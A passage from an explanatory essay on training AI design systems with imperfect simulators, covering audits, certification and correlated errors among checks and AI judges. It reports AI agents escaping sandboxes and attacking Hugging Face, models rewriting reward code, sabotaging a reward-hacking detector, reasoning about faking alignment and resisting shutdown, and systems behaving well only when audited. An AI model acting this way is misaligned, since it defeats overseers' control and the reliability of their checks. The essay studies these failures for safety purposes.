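Savings on real hardware have been smaller than in the invented example. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested how well a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate handled other things. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, rebuilt each real test in a simulator, and added up to 700 simulated objects. With 60 real objects, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved a little over 25% of the hardware trials otherwise needed for the same precision. For a second, more general robot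 controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%.

When the researchers limited that controller to three of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials. The simulations distinguished easy positions from hard ones but did not predict which objects would be difficult. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the precision depends on how much the errors vary across the few real trials.

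Poor predictions can even make the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ gives the simulator less weight when its predictions seem uninformative, but it has to judge this from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when it pays off. For normally distributed data, the correlation between predictions and measurements has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

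With twenty trials, that is 0.24. A more careful version, which chooses the weight on one half of the data and applies it to the other, needs a correlation of at least 0.35. A reasonable simulator should reach that on varied designs, but it may not on the best designs from a long search, whose simulated scores are nearly the same.

The method also has conditions that a company could easily break. Engineers must choose the tested designs at random from the set they want to describe, and they must not have used the test results to build or adjust the simulator. If the company uses its twenty measurements to correct the simulator by Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, it can't use the same twenty to check how accurate the corrected version is. And if training continues, the system will produce different designs, so the 12-kilowatt correction may no longer apply.

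### A forecast of fusion ignition

Scientists at the National Ignition Facility try to learn as much as they can from a few expensive trials. The facility fires about ten full-scale shots a year, according to *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides about how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory forecast its first ignition.

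In August 2021, a shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy, and several attempts to repeat it did worse. The team used these shots to learn what tends to go wrong. It ran about 30,000 simulations, varying eight quantities such as the symmetry of the X-rays and the mixing of shell material into the fuel, and trained a neural network to imitate the results. For each real shot, the team then searched for values of those quantities that reproduced the measurements. This search takes about a million calculations, so the team needed to use the neural network in place of the full simulation.

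From the results, the team estimated how much conditions vary from shot to shot. It then applied this variation to a new design with a slightly thicker capsule and a laser energy of 2.05 megajoules instead of 1.9. The team didn't have time to run another 30,000 simulations, so it ran a few dozen and adjusted the existing network to fit them.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's leaders received the forecast a few days before the shot on 5 December 2022. It put the chance of ignition at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design, according to the laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The 2023 slides give 48% and 7%. The shot released 3.15 megajoules, more than the laser had delivered.

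When Brian Spears and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2025, they gave a probability of 74%. The original forecast was about 50%, and later changes to the model's physics had raised it, as Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* explains. The original forecast is better evidence because the team made it before anyone knew the result. Adjusting a model after a shot may improve it, but that shot is then no longer an independent test of the model.

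Even the original forecast proves little on its own. A success is about seven times as likely under a forecast of 48% as under one of 7%, so it counts against a model that predicted failure, but it barely helps to distinguish a forecast of 50% from one of 74%. Kelli Humbird, who worked on the forecast, said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team also forecast later shots with the same laser energy, and reported in its slides that the results supported the predictions.

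This method corrects the simulator's inputs, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan's adds a separate discrepancy term to the output. Correcting the inputs lets the physics carry the correction over to a new design, but only if the team has found the right causes. If the surrogate attributes a loss to mixing when it comes from an effect missing from the simulator, it can match every past shot and still give wrong predictions for a capsule that mixes less. This risk was smaller for the 2022 design, which was close to the tested one, than it would be for a new kind of generator.

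### How engineers certify what they can't fully test

The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in September 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Its weapons laboratories must still assess every year whether the stockpile would work. They use simulations, data from the old tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They summarise much of the evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

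The margin $M$ is the distance between the expected performance and the point where the device would fail. The uncertainty $U$ is how far the expected performance and the failure point could be wrong. For the 12-tesla magnet, suppose the steel case can withstand 80 megapascals, the expected load is 57, and the combined uncertainty is 10:

$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{80-57}{10} = 2.3$$

A ratio well above 1 means that the known errors are too small to overturn the case. Corrections like Kennedy and O'Hagan's are one way to estimate $U$. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes Los Alamos's own software, which includes a version of their method.

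A developer could reward designs for a high ratio instead of a high score. This would discourage the system from proposing designs at the edge of what the simulator allows, where a small error causes failure. But $U$ includes only the errors that engineers know about or can estimate. A system graded on the ratio could also raise it by finding designs for which the estimate of $U$ is too low.

The weapons laboratories have an advantage over a company with a new generator because the basic designs in the stockpile went through nuclear tests before 1992. The laboratories also try to keep the weapons close to those tested designs, whereas an AI system that searches for better designs has an incentive to move away from them.

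US aircraft rules address this concern. The maker of a large airliner may show by analysis alone that a structure is strong enough only if it resembles structures for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise, the maker has to run tests. Using calculations in place of some physical trials is called certification by analysis. A similar rule for AI training would let a simulator grade familiar designs and require bench tests for unfamiliar ones. The company would run out of prototypes once its AI system began producing many unfamiliar designs.

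Aircraft makers also use the occasional full-scale test to check their calculations. Wings have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006, Airbus bent the wings of an A380 on a test rig, and one broke slightly below the required load. Airbus strengthened the wing and, instead of breaking a second aircraft, used calculations informed by the test to show that the change was enough. The regulators could accept this because the test had shown where the wing broke and how close the predictions were.

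### What to do when an audit fails

Suppose the company's third prototype should produce 100 kilowatts but produces only 40. Engineers rule out a loose cable and find that the design exploits a fault in the simulator. The company can then penalise the AI system, repair the simulator, discard the training run or stop the project.

Penalising the system takes the least effort, because the company only has to give the design a low grade and continue training. But a grade that depends on a physical trial is an outcome signal, so the audit becomes part of outcome-based supervision. The system can earn better grades by designing a generator that works as intended, or by switching to an exploit that the test doesn't reveal. The simulator also still overrates every other design with the same fault.

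Repairing the simulator is more thorough, because it changes the grades of all those designs at once. Adding a missing term to an equation should improve predictions in general, while adding a rule that rejects designs like the failed one may only move the exploit somewhere else. Either way, the trial's result affects training through the repaired simulator. If the company repeats this cycle ten times, it will remove the exploits its tests can detect, but training will also have ten chances to produce a design that exploits a simulator error the tests can't detect.

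Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore describes using a model to design the next experiment and then feeding the data back to improve the model. Los Alamos plans a similar cycle for Prospero, its fusion language model. Such cycles are a sensible way to make progress in physics, but an experiment that helped shape the next design can't also serve as an independent check on that design.

Discarding the run seems safer, since the failed system learns nothing. However, the company will probably start another run, and a system survives only if it passes the audits. Suppose 20% of runs produce an honest system, 60% produce one with an exploit that the tests catch, and 20% produce one with an exploit that they miss. If the company discards failures until a system passes, the chance that it ends up with a hidden exploit is

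$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.2} = 50\%$$

The audits have helped, raising the chance that a system is honest from 20% to 50%. But they have also raised the chance that it has a hidden exploit from 20% to 50%, and by then every system the company keeps has a clean record.

Stopping the project keeps the audit meaningful, because no later system benefits from the result. It is also the most expensive choice, and a company that has already paid for training will be reluctant to make it. If the company stops and then starts a new project with a revised method, it is selecting among projects much as it would among runs.

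This selection is much weaker than ordinary training because twenty pass/fail results carry far less information than the simulator's 100,000 grades. One repair after one failed audit is very unlikely to teach a system to fool the test bench. The danger grows with the number of cycles and how much detail from each trial reaches the next round of training.

The company can limit the problem by dividing its prototypes in advance. It might use twelve to find and repair faults and keep eight for a final check after training ends, with a written commitment not to deploy the system if any of the eight fails. This gives a weaker guarantee, because eight passes show with 95% confidence only that the gamed share is below about 31%, compared with 14% for twenty.

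### What a short test can't show

Even an honestly run test measures only what happens during the test. Suppose the company runs all twenty generators for a month and none fails. If the risk of failure is the same every month, this result is compatible with a failure rate of 15% a month, or an average life of less than seven months. If the risk grows as the machines wear out, the company learns even less from the test about what will happen in twenty years.

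Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing. Metal fatigue depends largely on how many times a part is loaded and unloaded. A generator that starts once a day goes through about 7,300 cycles in twenty years, and a test rig that loads the steel case once a minute would match that in about five days. Corrosion and radiation damage are harder to speed up, because more heat or a stronger dose can cause changes that would not happen in normal use.

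A fast test can also give the wrong result. In the early 1950s, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin from its Comet airliner, and the section lasted for more than 16,000 cycles. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had earlier put the same test section under twice its working pressure to check its strength, which stretched the metal at the corners of the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers.

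The same weakness could affect the company's magnets. If its simulator leaves out fatigue, thinner steel makes a magnet cheaper without lowering its score. A system trained on that simulator would learn to make the case as thin as the strength check allows, and its designs could go through twenty month-long audits without a failure.

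## Whether training inside a simulation confines reward-seeking

A magnet with too little steel in its case could injure anyone near it, but the AI system that designed it may have only sent numbers to a simulator and received scores. This suggests that safety is a reason to prefer simulators, regardless of their price. If a system is going to learn to exploit its grader, an isolated program seems safer than a person it can deceive or a machine it can wreck.

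The confinement argument sets out this reasoning in four lines:

1. During training, the system's actions have consequences only inside a simulation, so only simulated consequences can earn reward.
2. Training therefore never reinforces a harmful act in the real world.
3. A system pursues reward only by the kinds of act that training has reinforced.
4. The trained system will therefore not pursue reward by harmful acts in the real world.

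The third line is easy to overlook, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### Isolating the system while it thinks

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* carefully defends the first two lines. Karnofsky's scheme trains only the thinking a system does while isolated, so Byrnes is confident that the scheme does not reinforce attempts to gain power in the real world. Training on simulated designs has a similar structure, but a simulator's score replaces the auditor's grade.

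Byrnes considered whether a system might accidentally break out of its isolation slightly and score better because it had reached the internet. Training would then reinforce breaking out, and the system would become bolder and more skilful at it. He called this "far-fetched", or at least easy to prevent with ordinary computer security. He thought a system that was trying to escape would probably be very hard to contain, but treated that as a separate problem.

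Byrnes does not accept that a system will do only the kinds of thing that training has reinforced. If people were living in a simulation, nobody would have rewarded them for affecting the world outside it, yet a few people do think about how they could do so. He suspects many more would if they knew the outside world existed and had evidence about how to influence it. A language model that designs magnets has that kind of information, because its training text covers computers, laboratories and the companies that train AI systems.

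### Leaving people out of the training

Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI" proposal, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), would restrict both what a system learns about and what it can affect. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything outside its sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the effects of its actions. Without detailed models of people, the system should be much worse at deceiving them.

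This makes the third line of the confinement argument more plausible, since a system that knows nothing about graders or companies can't easily make plans about them. Hubinger still thought that the best possible systems of this kind would probably have goals that conflicted with people's. He also pointed out that a system that thought only about its sandbox could build another system that thought about things outside it. In engineering, the second system might be a generator's control software.

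The neural network that controlled the Swiss tokamak comes close to STEM AI because it was never trained on anything about people, whereas Qwen3-4B was trained on a great deal of human writing before it learned to design lenses. Developers use language models for engineering partly because they can interpret a customer's brief, a safety rule or an old test report. Removing such a model's knowledge of people would also remove much of that ability, so the safest version of confinement suits narrow controllers better than general designers.

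### The breakout at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their sandboxes while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them joined the attack.

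The attack happened during an evaluation, which measures a model without training it, so the training in the months before is a better test of the confinement argument. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been training several research models by reinforcement learning since May. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents found ways to get both.

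OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. During the run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to what the model did in July. One agent, whose task was to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw in its testing interface to get the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

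This looks much like the accident that Byrnes considered far-fetched. Large training runs make such accidents likely, just as they make rare exploits likely. If a system takes 50 steps on each of 100,000 designs, and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on a way out, about five breakouts would be expected, and training could reinforce any that raised the score.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the attack, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. The isolation depended on both the sandbox and the security of a service it could reach. A developer who relies on confinement therefore has to secure everything the system can contact, and a capable system may find weaknesses that the developer's tests missed.

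### What the agents wanted

METR used AI models to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and that this interest was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the extra work did not improve their scores. This resembles reward-seeking, although the agents were trying to satisfy a grader they had partly imagined.

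Reward-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. Of the 100 agents, 21 were classified as wanting to help other agents or the group, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. METR relied heavily on AI agents for its analysis because the records were so long, and it did not check the classifications in detail. Its investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

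### How a physics simulator differs from a hacking test

Most physics simulators would give an AI system far less opportunity to escape than the OpenAI evaluation did. NeutronGym, for example, accepts a few numbers within fixed limits and returns the simulated results. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation could run their own programs and install software, and their task was to break into systems, which took the same skill as escaping.

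OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test, running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The July rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a design system would try to escape in ordinary use.

Some of the causes could still appear in engineering. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised channel. An engineering brief can also be impossible, for example if it asks for a 12-tesla magnet but permits no steel strong enough for the case. A system that gets no reward for pointing this out has a reason to look for another way to score.

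Advanced engineering work also needs more than a few numbers. A system might write its own analysis programs, install software libraries and run large calculations on shared computers. Each of these abilities makes training in a simulator more like the environment that the agents escaped from.

The simulator runs on a real computer. A simulated explosion damages nothing, but if the system alters the file that holds its score, it affects its actual training. The claim that only simulated consequences earn reward is true only if the system can't reach the programs and files that produce its grade.

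OpenAI's response included stricter isolation and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It is also making wider use of graders that judge how a system did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward it for stopping safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI is adding this process-based supervision for safety, in work where outcomes are easy to measure, whereas a generator company would turn to it because it had too few prototypes.

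### Whether reward hacking spreads

Even with perfect isolation, it would be unclear how a system would behave after training. Researchers have tested this by teaching language models to game one kind of task and then giving them another.

In an early study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts. The gaming had spread, though rarely, to a more serious act that training had never rewarded.

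Taylor, Chua and colleagues used much milder material in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained models to imitate more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and short programs. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions, and in some tests it tried to avoid being shut down. Because the models learned by copying examples, the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

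In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a model that had only learned to predict text and taught it several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on documents about them or by describing them in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it in programming environments that Anthropic used for its real models, choosing ones where the cheats worked. One cheat made the testing program stop early and report success.

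At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it became worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although nobody had trained it to do this. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers.

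Three remedies worked:

- Stopping the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misconduct.
- Ordinary safety training with chat-like questions made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Training on a wider range of situations worked better.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, although it still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers call this inoculation prompting.

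The third result suggests that how far cheating spreads depends partly on how the model interprets it. A company could tell its design system to find the designs that score highest in the simulator, including ones that exploit the simulator's faults, so that exploiting them would count as following instructions. Those designs would still be useless as generators, but engineers could use them to find and repair the faults, and the system might be less likely to learn that cheating is normal.

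These experiments used conversation and programming, not a physics simulator. A language model that knowingly cheats on a test may learn something different from one that comes across a magnet design whose stress the simulator underestimates. If the model doesn't recognise the fault, it has no reason to regard the design as cheating. The 12% figure therefore may not carry over to magnets. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because it used the company's own model and training environments.

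Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, placed language models in small simulated grids described in text, where the reward the model saw differed from a hidden measure of safe behaviour. In a grid with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden measure, even without special training. They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and the gap widened.

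The models settled on a profitable strategy before they discovered a safe one. More precise credit assignment and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem. This is good evidence that training on a simulated reward can entrench gaming of that reward, but it doesn't settle whether the gaming spreads to other work.

### Three accounts of what the system learns

A system that exploits a simulator might have learned a habit specific to that simulator or a general tendency to seek high grades. It might also have learned the intended task and exploited the simulator only by mistake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) offers a way to compare these explanations, based on how much reward each disposition would earn and how likely it was before training.

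In a simplified version, each disposition $i$ has a share $w_i$ of control over the system's choices and earns reward $r_i$. After each round of training, its new share is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i r_i}{\sum_j w_j r_j}$$

Suppose the aim of doing the intended task starts with 90% of the control over an AI's behavior, a habit of using one exploit has 9%, and the pursuit of grades has 1%. In a simulator with only the fault that this exploit uses, honest designs score 0.8 and exploits score 1. The company trains the AI for 20 rounds and then repairs the fault. In one case, the repaired simulator has a different fault, which the AI finds only when pursuing grades. In the other case, it has no faults, so an AI pursuing grades does the task properly and scores 0.8. The old habit scores 0.5 in both cases.

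| Disposition | At the start | After 20 rounds with the fault | 20 rounds later, with a new fault | 20 rounds later, with no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the intended task | 90% | 9% | 1% | 51% |
| Use the old exploit | 9% | 82% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Pursue grades | 1% | 9% | 99% | 49% |

Repairing one fault at a time eliminates the narrow habit but can leave the pursuit of grades driving the model's behavior. Training across several simulators with different faults would have a similar effect, because a habit that works in only one earns little in the others. Once no faults remain, doing the intended task and pursuing grades earn the same reward, so further training doesn't change the balance between them. The example probably exaggerates the speed of the change, because it assumes that the model pursues grades to some degree from the beginning and, when it does, finds each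 new fault immediately.

Schemers and mixtures of narrow habits can both fit training as well as reward-seeking systems do, and one of those habits might be tied to a simulator. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* broadens the reward-seeking type to include any system that pursues influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, or a close cause of that influence, such as a high grade.

The differences matter once the company builds every design and no simulator grades it:

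| What the system learned | What it would probably do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to the simulator | Keep proposing designs that exploit the old faults | Machines that fail |
| A general pursuit of grades | Look for whatever now serves as a grade, such as an acceptance test or a customer's rating | Deceiving customers or tampering with measurements |
| The intended task | Try to design machines that work | Honest mistakes, including errors learned from the simulator |
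| A long-term aim of its own | Design good machines until it has a better way to pursue the aim | A deliberate attempt to gain power |

The confinement argument is sound for the habit of exploiting the simulator, because the exploit has no use outside it. The argument is much weaker for the pursuit of grades, because a system that seeks high grades can target the reading on a real meter as easily as on a simulated one. If the system finds nothing that resembles a grade, the model gives no firm prediction, though the system might continue to work as it did in training.

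Good behaviour in training does not show which account is right. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, a version of Qwen3 scored very well on a test of whether it would accept interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out an important possibility, that an AI system's motives may change as it reflects on them.

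A mixture of explanations fits the evidence better than any single one. The misconduct of Anthropic's model spread from programming tests to other work, which is hard to explain as a narrow habit. But the model behaved well in conversation, and OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop with different instructions. These results show that the setting also has a strong influence.

### When the system knows what is real

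How a system behaves after training may also depend on whether it can tell a simulation from reality. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested a related ability by asking models to separate test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later models may well do better. In engineering, the clues could be obvious, since a training brief gets a score within minutes while a real one comes with a customer, suppliers and a delivery date.

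A system that can't tell simulation from reality will carry the habits it learned in simulation into the real world. If it learned to control a generator in a simulator where an explosion only ended the attempt, it might take the same risks with a real generator. But its behaviour in an audit should be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

A system that can tell a simulation from real work might confine its reward-seeking to the simulator, as a pilot might crash a flight simulator out of curiosity but never a real aircraft. But the same ability would also let the system behave well whenever it expected an audit, which would make audits less reliable.

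The July attack offers some evidence that knowing what is real does not reliably lead to restraint. METR found that the agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few withdrew for ethical reasons, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents tried to.

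The effect on audits depends on how well the system recognises them. Suppose it games none of the designs it realises engineers will build, and 90% of the rest. If it recognises 80% of audits, each audit has an 18% chance of exposing a gamed design, and twenty audits have a 98% chance of exposing at least one. If it recognises 99% of audits, the chance for twenty audits falls to 17%.

The company can remove the most useful clue by choosing which designs to build only after the system has submitted them. If it picks them at random from the ordinary training designs, the system can't work honestly only on the ones that will become prototypes. This protects the audits during training, but it does little to guard against a system that changes its behaviour once it learns that testing is over and every design goes straight to a customer.

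## When simulators, judges and audits miss the same fault

A company can use several checks to guard against a system that games one of them. The generator company could train the system on simulator scores, ask judges to review the designs and build a few of them as audits. The extra checks add less protection if they miss the same faults than if they miss different ones.

### The arithmetic of two checks

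Suppose reviewers miss 30% of gamed designs, and a second simulator, which plays no part in training, misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 for independent checks and rises as they come to miss the same designs. With a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. The second simulator alone would let through 20%, so the reviewers stop only about a quarter of the gamed designs that get past it. With independent errors, they would stop 70%.

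Correlated failures matter more as the number of checks grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the methods fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens in 10% of cases, the same failure rate as a single method.

Errors can be correlated even if neither check influences the other. In this invented example, the reviewers and the second simulator work independently on each kind of fault, but both find metal fatigue difficult:

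| Kind of fault | Share of gamed designs | Reviewers miss | Second simulator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Metal fatigue | 20% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

The totals match those in the earlier example, and the correlation is again about 0.5. Almost all the gamed designs that pass both checks involve fatigue.

The 15% figure also holds only if the mix of faults stays the same. If the company penalises every gamed design that either check catches, training will discourage ordinary faults much more than fatigue faults. Once all the remaining gamed designs involve fatigue, both checks miss 72% of them. A month-long audit would probably miss them too.

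### How checks come to share errors

Reviewers of a magnet usually judge its strength from a simulator's stress calculation, because they can't work out the stresses by eye. If the calculation shows nothing unusual at a sharp corner, they have little reason to ask about it. A second simulator often uses the same equations and material data, so it can miss the same fault. Audits are less independent than they look, because engineers decide what to measure based on what they think could go wrong. If the simulation didn't show fatigue and the reviewers didn't ask about it, probably nobody will fit the sensors that would detect a growing crack.

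Having different people develop each check doesn't remove the problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

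Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

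The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs, and that using several versions could still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused these critics of inaccuracy.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

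In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies.

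Combining the programs still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million. This slightly overstates the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's mistakes, but it couldn't remove a mistake that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

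Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

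### When an AI system writes the simulator

These results matter for machine design because a simulator is also a program, and a company may ask an AI system to write it. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* reports that when language models wrote simulation code, the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. The paper abandoned that approach and generated physics problems automatically instead.

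Code that runs with the wrong physics is more dangerous than code that fails to run, because everyone can see when code doesn't run. *WorldSolver* (2026) is a benchmark of 168 tasks, based on computer graphics papers, in which AI agents write the part of a simulation that computes how things move. It checks separately whether the code runs, whether the motion looks right and whether it is physically plausible. Developers of engineering simulators also need to check these separately, since a simulated generator can look convincing on a screen while producing more energy than it should.

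The risk is greatest when one model both writes the simulator and designs the machines. Suppose the model leaves out fatigue when it chooses the thickness of a magnet's steel case. It may leave fatigue out of the simulator for the same reason, and the simulator will then give the thin case a high score. This can happen without any cheating, and the score will still seem to confirm the design. Having a different company's model write a second simulator would help, though probably less than the number of simulators suggests.

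### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges might catch what the simulators miss, but considerable evidence shows that their errors are correlated too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

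*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models whose answers resemble their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In one comparison, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A generator company that uses related models to design magnets and to judge the designs should therefore expect the judge to be too generous.

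Adding judges helps less than it seems to. The usual measure is the effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

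Kohli's reference answers were majority votes among 100 people, and people disagree on some of the questions, so part of the shared error may be a shared interpretation. But panels on other tasks give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so changing the model helped more than rewording the prompt.

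Using better judges doesn't solve the problem, because their errors can still overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On one set of questions, each model chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the two-check formula, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 4.8% at this correlation.

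Adding weak judges to a panel of strong ones can make it more diverse but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

MONA depends on forecasts of how a step will turn out, and AI forecasters may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models across 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If a company replaced its human overseers with several AI forecasters, those forecasters could all approve the same bad step.

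None of these studies asked AI judges to review machines. The correlations could be lower where judges can check a claim against measurements, or higher where they were all trained on the same few textbooks.

### Measuring the overlap

The company can estimate how often two checks miss the same faults without building anything. Engineers could insert known faults into 200 designs, give them to the reviewers and the second simulator, and count the designs that pass both. With the earlier miss rates, they would expect about 12 if the errors were independent and 30 if the correlation were 0.5. But the test covers only faults they already know how to insert.

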